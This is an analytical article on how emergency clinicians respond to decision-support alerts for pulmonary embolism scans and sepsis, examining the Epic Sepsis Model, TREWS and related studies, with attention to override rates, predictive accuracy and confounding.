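All 25 clots in the override group were in patients who had not had a D-dimer test. The software had advised giving them this blood test, not sending them home. The result would probably have been raised in nearly all of them and led to the same scan somewhat later. The 25 clots therefore show that some of the doctors' suspicions were correct, but not that the advice was dangerous.

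The yield is also lower partly because D-dimer testing removes patients without clots from the group that gets scanned. Suppose 1,000 patients have low scores and 42 of them have a clot. Scanning everyone gives a yield of 4.2%. If doctors test everyone's D-dimer first, and half the results are normal and none of those patients has a clot, they scan the other 500 and the yield is 8.4%, even though they suspected the same patients. Yan's team got similar results when they compared only patients with low scores, but this doesn't remove the problem, because every low-score patient in the "followed" group had a raised D-dimer. The study is good evidence that skipping the D-dimer test wastes scans, but weaker evidence about whether doctors suspect the right people.

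*Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* covers 2,811 scans at three sites. The yield was 11.3% without a prior D-dimer and 9.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't rule out a benefit from D-dimer testing, because the comparison includes high-risk patients, who are supposed to be scanned without the blood test and would raise the yield in the untested group.

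The average yield of 4.2% may also include some well-founded overrides. Suppose 100 of the 589 patients had a risk factor that the score leaves out, and 12% of them had a clot. They would account for 12 of the 25 clots, and the yield among the other 489 would be only 2.7%. The doctors would have been right to worry about the 100 and mostly wrong about the rest, but Yan's figures would be the same. A clear scan also doesn't prove that a doctor was wrong to order it, since about eight in nine scans were clear even when doctors followed the advice.

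Some evidence suggests that such patients exist. Emma Simon, Soterios Gyftopoulos and colleagues at New York University reviewed 212 emergency visits that led to a scan in early 2016. According to Health Imaging's *What guideline-discordant ordering for CT pulmonary angiography studies can reveal*, 46 of the scans (22%) went against all three scoring methods the team tried, and 18 of those 46 patients (39%) had a known risk factor that the scores omit. AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* gives pregnancy and chronic kidney disease as examples. This makes it harder to call the 18 scans careless, but it doesn't establish that they were justified, since a patient can have an extra risk factor and still be at low risk overall.

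In the same study, 53 of the scans went against the Wells advice when the researchers gave every patient the 3 points for the doctor's opinion, compared with 79 when they didn't. This one subjective item therefore determined whether 26 scans, about an eighth of the total, counted as following the advice. A doctor who has already decided to order a scan presumably thinks an embolism is fairly likely, and could answer accordingly.

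Whether a 4.2% chance of a clot justifies a scan depends on the threshold for action. A French trial, *A Computerized Handheld Decision-Support System to Improve Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis*, counted an embolism as ruled out once its probability fell below 5%. By that standard the average overridden patient in Boston needed no scan, though the margin is thin (the 95% interval around 4.2% runs from about 2.9% to 6.2%). But *RESPECT-ED*, a study of Australasian emergency departments, gives typical American yields as 4–10%, so the scans that Boston doctors ordered against advice found clots about as often as ordinary scans at some other American hospitals.

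The scans hardest to justify were those of the 26 patients who had a normal D-dimer blood test, none of whom had a clot. A similar study in Connecticut also found no clots in 15 such patients. With 41 scans in all, the true rate of clots could still be as high as 7%, but neither result suggests that the doctors had noticed something the blood test missed.

### A department that had its software removed

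That Connecticut study took place at Norwalk Hospital, where the emergency doctors had adopted the software by consensus. From March to June 2008, anyone ordering the scan or a D-dimer test for a suspected embolism had to fill in the Wells items on screen. *Effectiveness and acceptability of a computerized decision support system* (2011) gives the results for 393 patients. Doctors skipped the algorithm or went against it in 105 cases (26.7%).

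When clinicians followed the decision support, 28 of 168 scans (16.7%) found a clot. Subtracting these from the totals leaves roughly 60 other scans, which found about one clot. The gap between the two groups is much larger than in Boston. The share of all scans that found a clot rose from 8.3% to 12.7%, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

This study also included patients who were never scanned, so it recorded a kind of override that Yan's data could not. Doctors declined to scan 44 patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk. One was later found to have an embolism and another a clot in a deep vein. *Mandatory assignment of modified Wells score*, a study of another compulsory tool, also found both too much scanning (19.3% of patients) and too little (13.5%).

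The Norwalk doctors asked the hospital to remove the software when the study ended, and it did. They objected to the time it took and preferred to rely on intuition. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), the software added one or two minutes of work at most, and no doctor used the space provided to explain an override. Two minutes is several times what senior doctors in the other Connecticut study typically spent per patient on entering orders. Individual doctors' non-adherence rates ranged from 4.8% to 31%, so some evidently found the tool tolerable.

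### Why doctors ignored similar tools elsewhere

Alexander Goehler and colleagues, also from Brigham and Women's, tried to avoid this sort of rejection by building their tool with emergency doctors' help and setting up a team to respond quickly to complaints. Radiology Business' *Physicians largely ignore CDS implemented to reduce unnecessary imaging* describes the pilot, which ran for seven months in 2015 in the emergency department of a 1,500-bed hospital. The software recommended changing 55% of 872 scan orders, or about 480. Doctors changed or cancelled 4% of those, or about 19, even though more than 200 emergency clinicians surveyed beforehand had largely agreed that the scan was overused. The 96% override rate is as high as the one for opioid alerts in Colorado.

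Goehler's team suspected that the alert came too late. A trainee or physician assistant often enters the order after the senior doctor has already decided on it, and is unlikely to question that decision because of an alert. Doctors may also order a scan they expect to be clear, for instance to discharge someone sooner when beds are scarce, or to check for several diseases at once. The Wells score does not account for either purpose. These explanations are the researchers' guesses, not reasons the doctors gave.

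The best source for clinicians' reasons in their own words is a study of two New York emergency departments that used another Wells-based tool. The tool opened when a clinician ordered a test and answered "yes" when asked whether they were considering an embolism. Clinicians could dismiss it at any time, and Zhang and colleagues report that they did so in 65% of cases. Most of these dismissals were non-use rather than overrides, because a clinician who closes the tool before entering the items never gets a score to disagree with.

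Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 12 of these clinicians. Many thought the tool added nothing because they already knew the score. "I have done the scoring in my head," one said. Richardson's team doubted this because the score has seven items with different weights. They cite a survey about a simpler rule for ankle injuries, in which 89.6% of clinicians reported using the rule always or most of the time but only 30.9% correctly remembered its components.

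Others distrusted the score because it leaves out risk factors such as smoking and the contraceptive pill. Many feared missing a clot, mainly because it could lead to a lawsuit or an internal review, not because they expected the patient to come to harm. One argued that "the threshold to test here is 0%". Yet only one of the 12 knew of an emergency clinician who had been sued over a missed embolism.

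One clinician mistakenly thought that a patient's risk before the scan didn't matter, because "you'll either see it or you won't". The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, puts the scan's specificity at 98%, so about 2% of patients without a clot will appear to have one. At that rate, about 12 of the 25 clots found in Boston's override group would be false, compared with about 44 of the 270 in the other group. The real numbers are probably lower, because Yan's team excluded the smallest and most doubtful clots, but false findings would still make up a larger share of the clots found in low-risk patients.

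Time is harder to assess as a reason for dismissing the tool. Interviewees told Richardson's team that they dismissed it because it wasn't useful, not because it was slow, but they also stressed the importance of removing even one click. *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same group's survey of 50 users, in which 86% felt annoyed when the tool appeared and 78% agreed that good doctors don't need it. Clinicians also had to enter facts that were often already in the record. Zhang and colleagues showed that software could fill in most of these. Their automatic score put 92.1% of patients in the same risk group as a chart review did, but it found only 15 of the 28 patients with signs of a leg clot, mostly because those signs appeared only in the doctor's notes.

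Clinicians who used the New York tool had a yield 38% higher than those who didn't. *Higher Imaging Yield with CDS* estimates that universal use would have avoided 1,422 scans. This estimate assumes that the tool caused the whole difference and that nobody would have missed a clot. The first assumption is doubtful because clinicians chose when to use the tool.

### Where the software lasted

Hartford Hospital in Connecticut kept its tool. In *Knowledge Translation of the PERC Rule for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, Drescher, Fried and colleagues describe how the department first trained its staff, then emailed anyone who went against the protocol to ask why, and showed senior doctors how their scan use compared with their colleagues'. The protocol also let doctors rule out an embolism in some low-risk patients with a short checklist and no blood test. Clinicians followed the protocol for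 66% of scans. Those scans found a clot 18.4% of the time (one per 5.4 scans), compared with 9.2% (one per 10.9 scans) when clinicians didn't follow it.

Scans fell by 16%, from 10.53 to 8.81 per 1,000 visits. But the overall share of scans that found a clot stayed at about 15%, so the hospital found roughly 28 fewer clots in the second year despite more visits. The difference might be trivial clots that were better left undetected, or there may have been fewer clots to find that year, or doctors may have missed some that mattered. Drescher's team didn't follow the patients to find out.

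The French trial is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned departments to the software. Ten emergency departments got it on handheld computers, and ten got posters and pocket cards. Doctors could enter either a score's estimate of the risk or their own. After each test result, the software advised them to stop or continue testing. The share of patients with an appropriate series of tests rose by 19.3 percentage points more in the computer group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 35.6).

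Some of that gain may come from better record-keeping. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) on the trial, doctors recorded an initial risk estimate for 83.3% of patients in the computer group and 37% in the paper group. When the estimate was missing, the researchers assumed the value that made the testing look worst, which would have counted against the paper group far more often. They didn't measure whether the doctors liked the software or how much time it took.

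## The Epic Sepsis Model and its false alarms

Unlike the drug and scan alerts described so far, which respond to a doctor's order, a sepsis alert can appear before anyone has ordered anything, because the software recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour. One of the most widely used sepsis programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose medical record system covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

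### What sepsis is and why hours matter

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in much milder illnesses. A 70-year-old with a fever and a cough could have pneumonia that needs only tablets, or could be hours from organ failure.

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) notes that no validated reference test for sepsis exists, so researchers define it by rules. Sepsis-3, the usual rule in research, requires a suspected infection (a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three rules to the same 198,494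 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, depending on the rule.

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and often intravenous fluids. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% relative rise in mortality for each hour of delay, which would raise a 10% risk of death to about 10.4%. The estimate is uncertain because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make delay look safer than it is. But if it is roughly right, giving antibiotics ten minutes sooner makes little difference. An alert would help most when nobody suspects sepsis and the patient might otherwise wait many hours for treatment.

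### From score to alert

Epic released the first version of the model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications. The penalty keeps the weights small to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. Epic built and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

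*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommends setting the alert cut-off between 5 and 8. The University of Michigan chose 6.

Hospitals also decide what the alert looks like. *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024), from Ochsner Health, describes the passive alerts that emergency staff get at this large Louisiana-based hospital group. A score of 10 to 19 produces an orange alert and a score of 20 or more a red one. The red alert prompts the clinician to order a lactate test (a blood test that can show whether tissues are short of oxygen) and goes to the attending doctor's phone.

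### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

The score reached 6 in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those involved sepsis, giving a positive predictive value of 12%. The sensitivity was 33%. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

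Nobody answered these 6,971 alerts. According to Kamran and colleagues, the study left out stays in which clinicians could have received a live one. It therefore can't give an override rate, but it does show how doctors treated these patients without the software's help:

| Stays in which the score reached 6 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 87.9% |
| Sepsis, and the patient got timely antibiotics | 660 | 9.5% |
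| Sepsis, and the patient did not get timely antibiotics | 183 | 2.6% |

A clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right about the diagnosis in 88% of cases. In another 9%, dismissal would probably have made little difference, because the patient got timely antibiotics anyway. Only about one alert in 38 concerned a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late. Still, there were 183 such patients at one hospital in less than a year, and some might have benefited a great deal from earlier treatment.

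It isn't clear how well these results apply to emergency departments. The cohort included only admitted patients, so it leaves out those whom emergency doctors sent home. The main figures also combine all parts of the hospital. In Kamran's later study at the same hospital, only about 23% of the scores came from the emergency department.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test. It covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments in Houston, where an interruptive alert appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. There was an alert in 7,183 visits (4.9%). The PPV was 31.4% and the sensitivity 41.5% for sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, but 7.6% and 14.7% for sepsis in the six hours after the alert.

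The median warning time was zero minutes, and in half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. About a quarter of the "false" alerts on the six-hour measure were therefore for patients who had sepsis at some point. The six-hour figures are somewhat unreliable, because the paper gives two different counts (550 and 1,126) of patients who developed sepsis within six hours of an alert.

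### Epic's reply and the differences between hospitals

Epic objected to the Michigan study's cut-off of 6, telling Healthcare IT News that a higher one, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. Hospitals can set different cut-offs for different staff, but 6 was within Epic's own recommended range. With a higher cut-off, the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. Changing the cut-off also can't improve the AUC.

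According to Michigan Medicine, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and the codes don't show the hour when sepsis began, so they are of little use for checking whether a warning came in time.

Michigan may also have been a hard test for the model. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier validations, so results from one hospital are a poor guide to how the model will perform at another.

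### Predictions made after doctors already suspect sepsis

The lowest of those AUCs, 0.47, comes from Kamran and colleagues, who examined how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score may rise and trigger an alert. A retrospective study could count that alert as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

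Kamran's team analysed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They used the highest score from each stay, then repeated the analysis with progressively earlier time limits. They calculated sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) at a cut-off score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
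| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than guessing. When the team tested each kind of order separately, the AUC fell most for predictions made before a blood culture order, to 0.53.

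The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicions. But early predictions also rely on less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran's team built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the decline may reflect the difficulty of early prediction. Under either explanation, the alert was of little use to doctors who didn't yet suspect sepsis.

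Others have misreported these AUCs as shares of patients. The University of Michigan press release stated that the model could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) similarly states that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then 53%. But an AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, not how many it flags. The share of sepsis patients it flagged is the sensitivity in the table, which falls to 20%.

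### Why clinicians may dismiss a correct alert

Suppose a doctor examines the 70-year-old at two o'clock, suspects sepsis, and orders a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. At twenty past two, her score passes 6 and triggers an alert for possible sepsis. The doctor closes it and carries on. In a log of clicks, this would count as overriding a true alert, even though the patient got prompt treatment.

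If most alerts are false and many of the true ones arrive late, clinicians have a reason to dismiss both kinds. The next alert looks the same on screen, but it might be for a patient whose sepsis nobody has suspected. This is an inference from the timing of the alerts, since neither the Michigan validations nor the Houston study recorded what clinicians did with each one.

Some direct evidence suggests that the number of alerts wore staff down. EHRIntelligence reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek describes a significant jump in alerts across four health systems at that time, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, so a model trained on earlier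 patients could easily give COVID-19 patients high scores.

Logs can also make clinicians look more compliant than they are. In 2023, Ochsner Health noticed that staff were ordering lactate tests and then cancelling them before anyone drew blood. A dashboard that counts orders would record each one as an accepted alert. Ochsner responded by adding a "Sepsis WATCH" option, in which nurses check the patient's vital signs every hour for four hours. Some clinicians may have cancelled because they weren't sure the patient had sepsis and preferred to wait.

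### The claim that staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts

Mirugwe also writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This is weak evidence of an 87% override rate, because Mirugwe doesn't name the health system or explain what "acknowledged" meant. Mirugwe cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Edelson and colleagues. That paper compares scores for general deterioration, so it is an unlikely source for a figure about responses to sepsis alerts. The same paragraph of the commentary contains the misreported AUCs.

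"Acknowledgement" could mean nearly opposite things. At Ochsner, a clinician who decides against the recommended orders selects an "acknowledgement reason", and one option for the red alert is "Cancelling order, disregard protocol." In that system, acknowledging an alert can mean overriding it. At the San Diego hospitals, nurses could close an alert without acknowledging it, so acknowledgement there meant giving some response. If the 13% has this second meaning, the other 87% would mostly be alerts that staff didn't use, and nobody could tell how many of those they had read. Without a definition and a named hospital, the 13% shouldn't be compared with the override rates for drug or scan alerts.

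### A trial in which alerts also went to pharmacists

The strongest evidence in the model's favour comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a five-month randomised trial with 598 patients in its emergency department. All received standard sepsis care. For 285 of them, the software also displayed a warning flag in the record and notified an emergency department pharmacist.

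The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those in the group without alerts.

Epic's nursing director emphasised in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the alerts were fairly unobtrusive and that pharmacists and physicians worked on them as a team. The pharmacist seems important because, if a busy doctor ignores the flag, a second person can still review the chart and prepare the drug. But the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether the flag alone would have had any effect.

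The extra days out of hospital are harder to explain. If mortality changes by 4% per hour, a gain of 42 minutes would lower the risk of death by about 3% in relative terms, which seems too little to produce a difference of 1.6 days. The difference may be partly due to chance, or the alerts may have improved care in ways other than speed.

The result also may not apply to hospitals like Michigan's. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in which the first version of the model had an AUC of 0.77 in a safety-net hospital's emergency department, well above Michigan's 0.63, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with the model.

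### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's cut-off so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

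| Health system | AUC | PPV | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 25% | 71.5% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 60.3% | 20.0% |

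The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPVs from 7% to 14%. The objection about timing also largely doesn't apply to the new version. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it flagged before that first order, the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

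False alarms remain common, though. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total but wouldn't make the remaining alerts any more accurate. At Michigan the PPV was 13%, barely above the 12% in 2021, though the model now flagged 60% of cases instead of 33%. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.)

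The last column of the table is especially relevant to emergency departments. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases, including people who were already very ill when they arrived, and the model can't alert clinicians to these patients in time.

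Live alerts also make the model's accuracy harder to measure, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help to define the patient as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the new version at Mass General Brigham in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The overall AUC was 0.89. With a cut-off of 9, the model flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases a median of 3.4 hours ahead, but it flagged 21.2% of all visits, and the PPV was 11.4%. No cut-off gave a PPV above 50%.

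The AUC of 0.89 makes the task look easier than it is. Emergency staff discharged 68% of these patients, and those with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to score low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors would find harder to sort, the AUC was only 0.75. The best-balanced cut-off for that group flagged 35.7% of patients, with a PPV of 19.5%.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. That fairly describes the predictions made before cultures and antibiotics, but the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. Lactate was the most common first order in Kamran's study, so it may be the best sign of when a doctor starts to worry.

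More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave Wong's team, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

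## Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins, UC San Diego and Duke

The best result for the Epic Sepsis Model came from Cleveland, where the alerts went to a pharmacist as well as the treating staff. Three university hospital groups built their own sepsis models and planned just as carefully who would receive each alert and what that person would do next. At Johns Hopkins, the alert appears in the doctor's patient list. At UC San Diego, it goes to the patient's nurse. At Duke, a nurse in another part of the hospital watched a dashboard and telephoned the emergency physician.

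### From icon to treatment order at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) in November 2017 in the emergency department of a 285-bed community hospital. It later extended the system to that hospital's wards and to four more hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C.

A machine-learning model scores each patient's sepsis risk from laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medical history. The developers left antibiotics out of the inputs, so prescribing them doesn't raise the score, although it could in Epic's first model. They set each hospital's cut-off at the score that would have caught 80% of its past sepsis cases.

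According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), the software at Johns Hopkins sent an alert only once a patient had both a high sepsis score and a sign of organ dysfunction. Clinicians had told the developers that they needed something they could check for themselves. The added requirement meant that some alerts came later, but doctors were more likely to believe them.

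The alert is an icon beside the patient's name, with no pop-up or pager message. A nurse can look at it first and pass the case on if the patient has signs of infection or confusion. The doctor (or another clinician who can prescribe) clicks the icon to see the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important ones. The doctor confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The same page shows which sepsis treatments the patient has had and lets the doctor order the rest.

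Suppose the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough has a blood test that shows her kidneys aren't working well. The icon appears, and the doctor might pause the alert until her chest X-ray is ready. In Seoul, that decision would have looked the same in the log as ignoring the alert.

### What the doctors did with the alerts

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged patients, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that users of most other systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts, unless the hospital has staff dedicated to responding.

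Clinicians answered 89% of the alerts but confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the patients they evaluated. They therefore overrode about 62% of the alerts they answered, close to the logged override rate for drug alerts in Seoul. The other 11% of alerts mostly went unused, although some doctors may have treated the patient without filling in the page.

The developers later applied a set of rules to the records to decide which patients had really had sepsis. Their published counts and percentages make it possible to work out roughly how the doctors' answers compared with that classification:

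| Clinician's evaluation | Sepsis by the later rules | No sepsis by the later rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Not confirmed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

Doctors rejected about three-quarters of the alerts for patients without sepsis and 29% of those for patients with it. They were fairly good at telling the two apart, and better than the Seoul doctors, who overrode slightly more than half of the relevant drug alerts. Some of the 2,200 rejections for patients with sepsis may have been correct, because the question on the page is whether the patient has sepsis now, and a few of these patients probably developed it later.

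About half of the confirmed patients never met the criteria for sepsis. Some may have had infections that doctors treated before their organs failed, and others may have received antibiotics they didn't need. The developers acknowledged that they had no measure of overtreatment.

### Who responded, and which patients they missed

The developers studied what affected responses to alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not yet ordered antibiotics when the alert appeared. Emergency clinicians were 1.22 times as likely as those on the wards to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently answered another alert were also more likely to do so. Emergency staff see most first alerts, so they get more practice, and they spend more of the shift in the electronic record. But recent experience may not be what made clinicians respond, since those who like the tool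 are more likely to have used it recently.

Clinicians were less likely to respond to an alert when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. This fits the overload explanation that Ancker and colleagues favoured in primary care, and the pattern appeared even though most users seem to have liked the tool.

The developers also examined mistaken dismissals. They studied 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alert a doctor had evaluated within three hours, and who later needed at least four days of antibiotics (or received them until they died or left for other care). Doctors had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They dismissed alerts more often when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, was younger, or was severely ill overall. They also did so more often in the evening and at night, and less often in the emergency department.

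Doctors were most likely to reject the software's advice when the signs of sepsis were missing or another illness hid them. Those are also the cases in which an alert is most useful, since a patient with obvious sepsis hardly needs one. Each dismissal could still be reasonable. If a patient has severe heart failure, that is a good explanation for breathlessness, and a doctor who gives litres of fluid because of an alert could do real harm.

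### Why the clinicians trusted TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 users, 13 physicians and seven nurses, at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Four of the physicians and three of the nurses worked in the emergency department. All 20 preferred TREWS to the rule-based pop-up it had replaced. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test whenever someone opened the chart, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

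Most of the 20 clinicians didn't understand the model behind TREWS, and some thought it simply checked measurements against fixed limits. They didn't mind, although the researchers had expected clinicians to distrust a model they couldn't understand. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching it with different patients, hearing what colleagues thought of it, and questioning the team that built it. Few had time to study features such as the stars.

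This casts some doubt on the popular explanation that the response rate was high because the developers were open about what triggers each alert. *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith's article for the American Medical Association, quotes an adviser who gives that explanation. The stars may have reassured people without anyone reading them closely, but the interviews suggest that the months of meetings, training and adjustments mattered more.

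The clinicians saw TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and made the diagnosis themselves. An emergency physician pointed out that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Several worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and just follow the tool, or that regulators would use such tools to force treatment on patients who didn't need it. When the interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted a clinical trial. Others said they would first need to dismiss an alert and later find out that the patient had sepsis.

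The interviewees had used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to discuss it with its developers, so the interviews probably missed its harshest critics.

### Deaths after confirmed and unconfirmed alerts

The most quoted result for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that the death rate in the study was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies adjusted death rates of about 14% with confirmation in that time and 18% without it. Boussina's San Diego team adds that patients with confirmed alerts had less organ failure and shorter stays.

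TREWS had flagged every patient in the study, which compared those whose alerts a doctor confirmed promptly with those whose alerts a doctor dismissed, confirmed late or never answered. Because the study had no patients without an alert, and the two groups differed in ways that affect survival, it doesn't show that TREWS cuts sepsis deaths by nearly a fifth.

To see how much this can matter, suppose an alert has no effect on 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while 400 have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 20% risk. Doctors confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 40% for the second.

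| | Typical patients | Complicated patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 480 | 160 | 80 of 640 | 12.5% |
| Alert not confirmed | 120 | 240 | 60 of 360 | 16.7% |

The 4.2-point gap is larger than the one in the real study, and the useless alert caused none of it. Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity, which would remove much of a difference like this. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, and a doctor may have dismissed an alert because of something seen at the bedside and never written down. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* also raises the possibility that slow responses came from small or overwhelmed teams, whose patients might have done worse with or without TREWS.

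The speed of treatment also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When doctors confirmed an alert within three hours, they ordered the first antibiotic a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment. If each hour of delay raises the risk of death by 4%, as a source cited by Dutta and colleagues estimated, this would account for a relative reduction of about 7%. Confirmation may have improved care in other ways, such as earlier fluids or closer monitoring. The rest of the 18.7% could well come from differences between the patients that the adjustment didn't account for.

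The study gives some reason to think that prompt attention to an alert helps, but it can't show how many patients would have died if Johns Hopkins had never installed TREWS. To find that out, the hospitals would have had to withhold alerts from some patients at random, as the Cleveland trial did.

The people who evaluated TREWS also stood to profit from it. Suchi Saria, the senior author, founded and owns shares in Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology. Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income from the licence, and the university also owns shares in the company. The authors disclosed these interests, which don't make the counts wrong but are a good reason to want an independent trial, particularly since the main result depends on choices about statistical adjustment.

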